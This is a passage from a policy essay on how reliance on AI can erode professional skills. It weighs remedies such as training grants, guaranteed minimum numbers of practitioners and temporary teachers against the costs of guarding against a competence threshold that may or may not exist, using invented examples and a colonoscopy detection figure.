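The objection is stronger when it concerns the ability to respond. Thomas Kane of Harvard University links a long decline in American pupils' progress to policymakers' retreat from holding schools to account for test results, which he thinks switched off an early warning system. Other explanations are possible, but a society that measures less will usually notice problems later. In the retirement example, a government that needs ten years to agree on a remedy would have to start discussing it by about year 25 to be safe, when 3,750 people are still practising.

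### Remedies for each pattern

If competence erodes gradually, a modest remedy brings a modest improvement. A government could put a small charge on each case that AI handles, or give employers a grant for each trainee. If the charge is too low, the profession will end up somewhat smaller than it should be, and the government can raise the charge later.

A threshold makes the same approach risky. The table shows the invented profession with different levels of training support. Employers would take on two trainees a year without support.

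| Trainees a year | Lasting headcount, no threshold | Lasting headcount, school needs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50 | 25 |
| 2.2 | 55 | 25 |
| 2.6 | 65 | 65 |
| 3.0 | 75 | 75 |

A grant that raises the intake to 2.2 only delays the school's closure from year 40 to year 54, though it looks like a success for decades because the headcount falls more slowly. The government would get much more for its money by raising the intake to 2.6.

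A guaranteed minimum number of practitioners suits this case better than a charge or grant, which leaves the final number to employers. Where skill depends on regular cases, concentrating those cases in a few centres can give some practitioners enough of them to stay skilled, as the hospital example showed. The guaranteed minimum would still not be enough if these practitioners did all their work with AI, so they would also need protected time to practise without it.

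A stock that has fallen too low to recover by itself needs different measures, and Battu describes two. One is to rebuild capacity directly to above the renewal threshold, for instance through apprenticeships and retraining. The other is to lower the threshold temporarily. In his example, a group whose capacity has fallen to 0.04 will keep losing it after AI is gone, because the threshold is about 0.05. If the group raises its exploration from 0.85 to 0.95, the threshold falls to about 0.013. After roughly three years, the group's capacity passes the old threshold, and the group can return to its normal exploration without losing the gain.

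If competence collapses past a threshold, temporary help does more than its size suggests. A hospital that has lost most of its teachers might borrow two for three years, give its trainees every suitable case and then run the training programme itself. If competence had instead declined linearly until no teachers were left anywhere, the same money would achieve nothing.

### The price of being wrong

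Guarding against a threshold that doesn't exist wastes money and may harm people. After the Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors' adenoma detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with it than without it. If AI explains that whole difference, a hospital that did a fifth of its examinations without AI to keep its doctors in practice would miss adenomas in about 6 more patients per 1,000. Practising on recorded or simulated cases would avoid these misses, though it might preserve less of the skill.

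Failing to guard against a real threshold could cost more than guarding against one that doesn't exist, but the loss would come later. Suppose keeping the invented profession's intake at 2.6 instead of 2 costs £180,000 a year, and reopening a closed school would cost £60 million. Over 40 years, the extra training costs £7.2 million, so it is worth paying for if the chance that the threshold exists is above 12 per cent. With interest at 3 per cent, that figure rises to about 23 per cent, because the cost of the training comes decades before the loss it prevents. These figures leave out the value of the extra practitioners' work, which would reduce the net cost of the extra training.

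Knowing the threshold would save most of the money. A regulator who knew that the school needed 60 practitioners could wait until year 30, when the headcount is still almost 65, to raise the intake. That would cost £1.8 million by year 40. Studying how small training programmes fail might therefore pay for itself even if most of them turned out to cope well.

The regulator should also be careful about whose advice it takes. A profession's members know most about how many teachers it needs, but they benefit if the official minimum is too high. AI suppliers have the opposite interest. An outside body could instead collect the evidence from small training programmes.

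If the evidence remains unclear, the regulator could start by keeping a few training places open, since that safeguard is the easiest to undo. It costs little compared with maintaining a full profession, and the regulator can close the places later if AI and its independent checks prove reliable. Reopening them after the last teacher has retired may be impossible.
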